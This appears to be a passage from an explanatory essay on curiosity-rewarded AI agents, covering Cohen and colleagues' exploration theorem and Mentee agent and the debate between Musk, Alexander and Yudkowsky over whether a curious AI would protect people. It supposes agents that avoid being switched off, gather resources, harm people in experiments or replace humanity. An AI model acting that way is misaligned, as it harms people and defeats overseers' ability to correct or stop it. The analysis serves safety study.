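The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent never gets close to receiving the maximum reward forever. The proof then goes as follows:

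1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting some situation but tries a certain sequence of actions there only a limited number of times.
2. Some computable environment is identical to the real one so far, except that trying the sequence once more would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent can't tell which of the two environments it is in. If it never tries the sequence again, it falls well short of the best possible reward in the second environment, which breaks its guarantee.
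4. It must therefore keep trying every such sequence, including any that has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk, for example, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 of them. Otherwise, it must eventually lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act. They point out that staff at mental hospitals know a person can use even a pen to kill themselves.

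The theorem applies to any event, such as a chemical spill or a person's death, as long as the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards shows whether it has happened. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. This general result matters more for other people's safety than the result about the agent's own destruction.

Cohen and colleagues show that the conclusion covers all known agents with such guarantees, including BayesExp, which explores by acting like a knowledge-seeker for a while. This is consistent with the 2013 result that a knowledge-seeker avoids traps, because an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one. An agent that must keep trying everything will sometimes enter traps it could not have recognised.

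An agent that treats information only as a means can avoid this by giving up. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never give a reward. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.59 and the safe action is worth 0.50, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that this action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the rewards would have started at step 101.

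AIXI can stop exploring in this way, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the danger. An agent rewarded only for information would still have something to learn from the uncertain action, because there is still a small chance that the action produces a reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose using information gain to make the agent cautious. Their agent, Mentee, has a mentor who can choose actions for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it doesn't explore and acts only to maximise its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards in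 the distant future count for little.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed over control in about 7 per cent of its steps. The test was small, and its mentor never made a dangerous mistake. They also warn that Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall, because it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

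### Experiments, resources and harm

A reward for information contains no term for harm. An agent with no other reward would run an experiment that hurts someone unless it expected to learn more by doing something else.

A penalty for harm in the extrinsic reward deters the agent only if it outweighs the curiosity reward the agent expects from the harm. If harming someone loses the agent 10 points and each bit of information earns it 2, the agent will harm someone whenever it expects to gain more than 5 extra bits by doing so. Some discoveries, like the rule behind a thousand stored 1s, yield far more than that. Curiosity does not prevent such trades, but a designer can, by capping the curiosity reward, as CDE does for language models, or by forbidding certain actions.

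Curiosity also gives an agent a reason to acquire sensors, computing power and energy, which let it run more experiments, and to avoid being switched off, which would end them. An agent that plans far ahead would take this into account, as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker does when it protects its code. The agent with the job and the three screens would not, because it looks only one step ahead and so would see no benefit in building a telescope today to learn something next year. How strongly a curious agent would pursue these goals therefore depends on both its curiosity and its ability to plan. Most of the curious machines described so far have played games or handled toys, so they provide little evidence about what a much more capable one would do.

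Curiosity gives an agent one reason not to destroy things, because it can't study them any further once they are destroyed. But this reason may not last. Suppose watching a rare animal provides 1 bit of information on the first day and half as much on each day after that. Dissecting the animal provides 1.5 bits on whichever day the agent does it, but ends the watching. If the agent values each day's information 10 per cent less than the previous day's, it will watch for three days and dissect the animal on the fourth. By then, another day of watching would provide 0.125 bits, while delaying the dissection by a day would reduce its value by 0.15 bits.

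### Whether a curious machine would protect people

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber argued that curiosity, in the form of a drive for compression progress, was the best and most moral goal to give an AI. He expected it to motivate science, art and the effort to understand the universe.

Elon Musk applied a similar idea to human survival when he launched xAI in 2023. Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that a programmed morality might flip into its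 opposite. He said only that the plan was the best he could come up with.

Alexander is sympathetic to the plan but thinks it would be dangerous if it worked. Scientists find fruit flies interesting, but their interest does not benefit the flies. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Its interest might also fade. Researchers have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments that were much worse for the rats once they had found out. Or the AI might scan everyone, keep simulations that take few resources to run, and dispose of the originals.

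Which part of this objection applies depends on the curiosity reward. An AI rewarded for surprisal might prefer noise to people, and one rewarded for learning progress or information gain would lose interest in people once it understood them. Musk's argument works only if the AI's reward avoids both problems.

The best defence of his argument is that people, unlike screen B, keep writing books, making discoveries and changing their societies, so an observer may never finish learning about them. This could well be true, but then the AI has a reason to keep people unpredictable in ways it can learn from, and wars and disasters might serve that purpose as well as prosperity. The argument also requires people to remain a better source of information than anything else the AI could make from the same resources. Alexander imagines an AI that replaces people with intelligent lizards after a thousand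 years of studying human happiness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), had already suggested a much duller replacement. In the discussion after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, he said that an AI seeking compression progress would build devices that encrypt very regular strings of digits with a random secret key and later reveal the key. Suppose a device encrypts a million 0s with a 256-bit key. To an AI that can't break the code, the result looks like a million coin tosses and takes about a million bits to store. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the digits with the key and a short rule, saving more than 999,000 bits. The device can then start again with a new key.

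This seems to conflict with Orseau's claim that knowledge can't be faked, but the two arguments assume different agents. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every possible key and would soon recognise the right one. Even if it had to wait for the device to reveal the key, an agent rewarded for information gain would learn at most 256 bits from it. The device exploits a reward for compression progress combined with limited computing power. Since every real machine has limited computing power, Yudkowsky's objection is a serious problem for Schmidhuber's proposal. It applies less strongly to an agent rewarded for information gain, but such an agent still has no reason to treat people well.

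Alexander also doubts that anyone could install the intended kind of curiosity. If developers reward an AI whenever its behaviour looks curious to them, it might explore jungle ruins, send probes to distant moons and pass every test. But it might have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could best achieve by emptying the solar system. A formula for curiosity would remove the need for human judges, but Alexander expects most formulas to be maximised by something people would find very boring, such as the coin or the encryption device.

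He finds little evidence for Musk's fear that a programmed morality would flip. OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to praise Hitler, and it refused when he tried to make it do so. He adds that if goals did tend to flip, a maximally curious AI could come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

Alexander accepts that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as people's safety doesn't depend on it. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible and, if it started cutting people up, tell it to stop. An AI built to be maximally curious would have no reason to obey.
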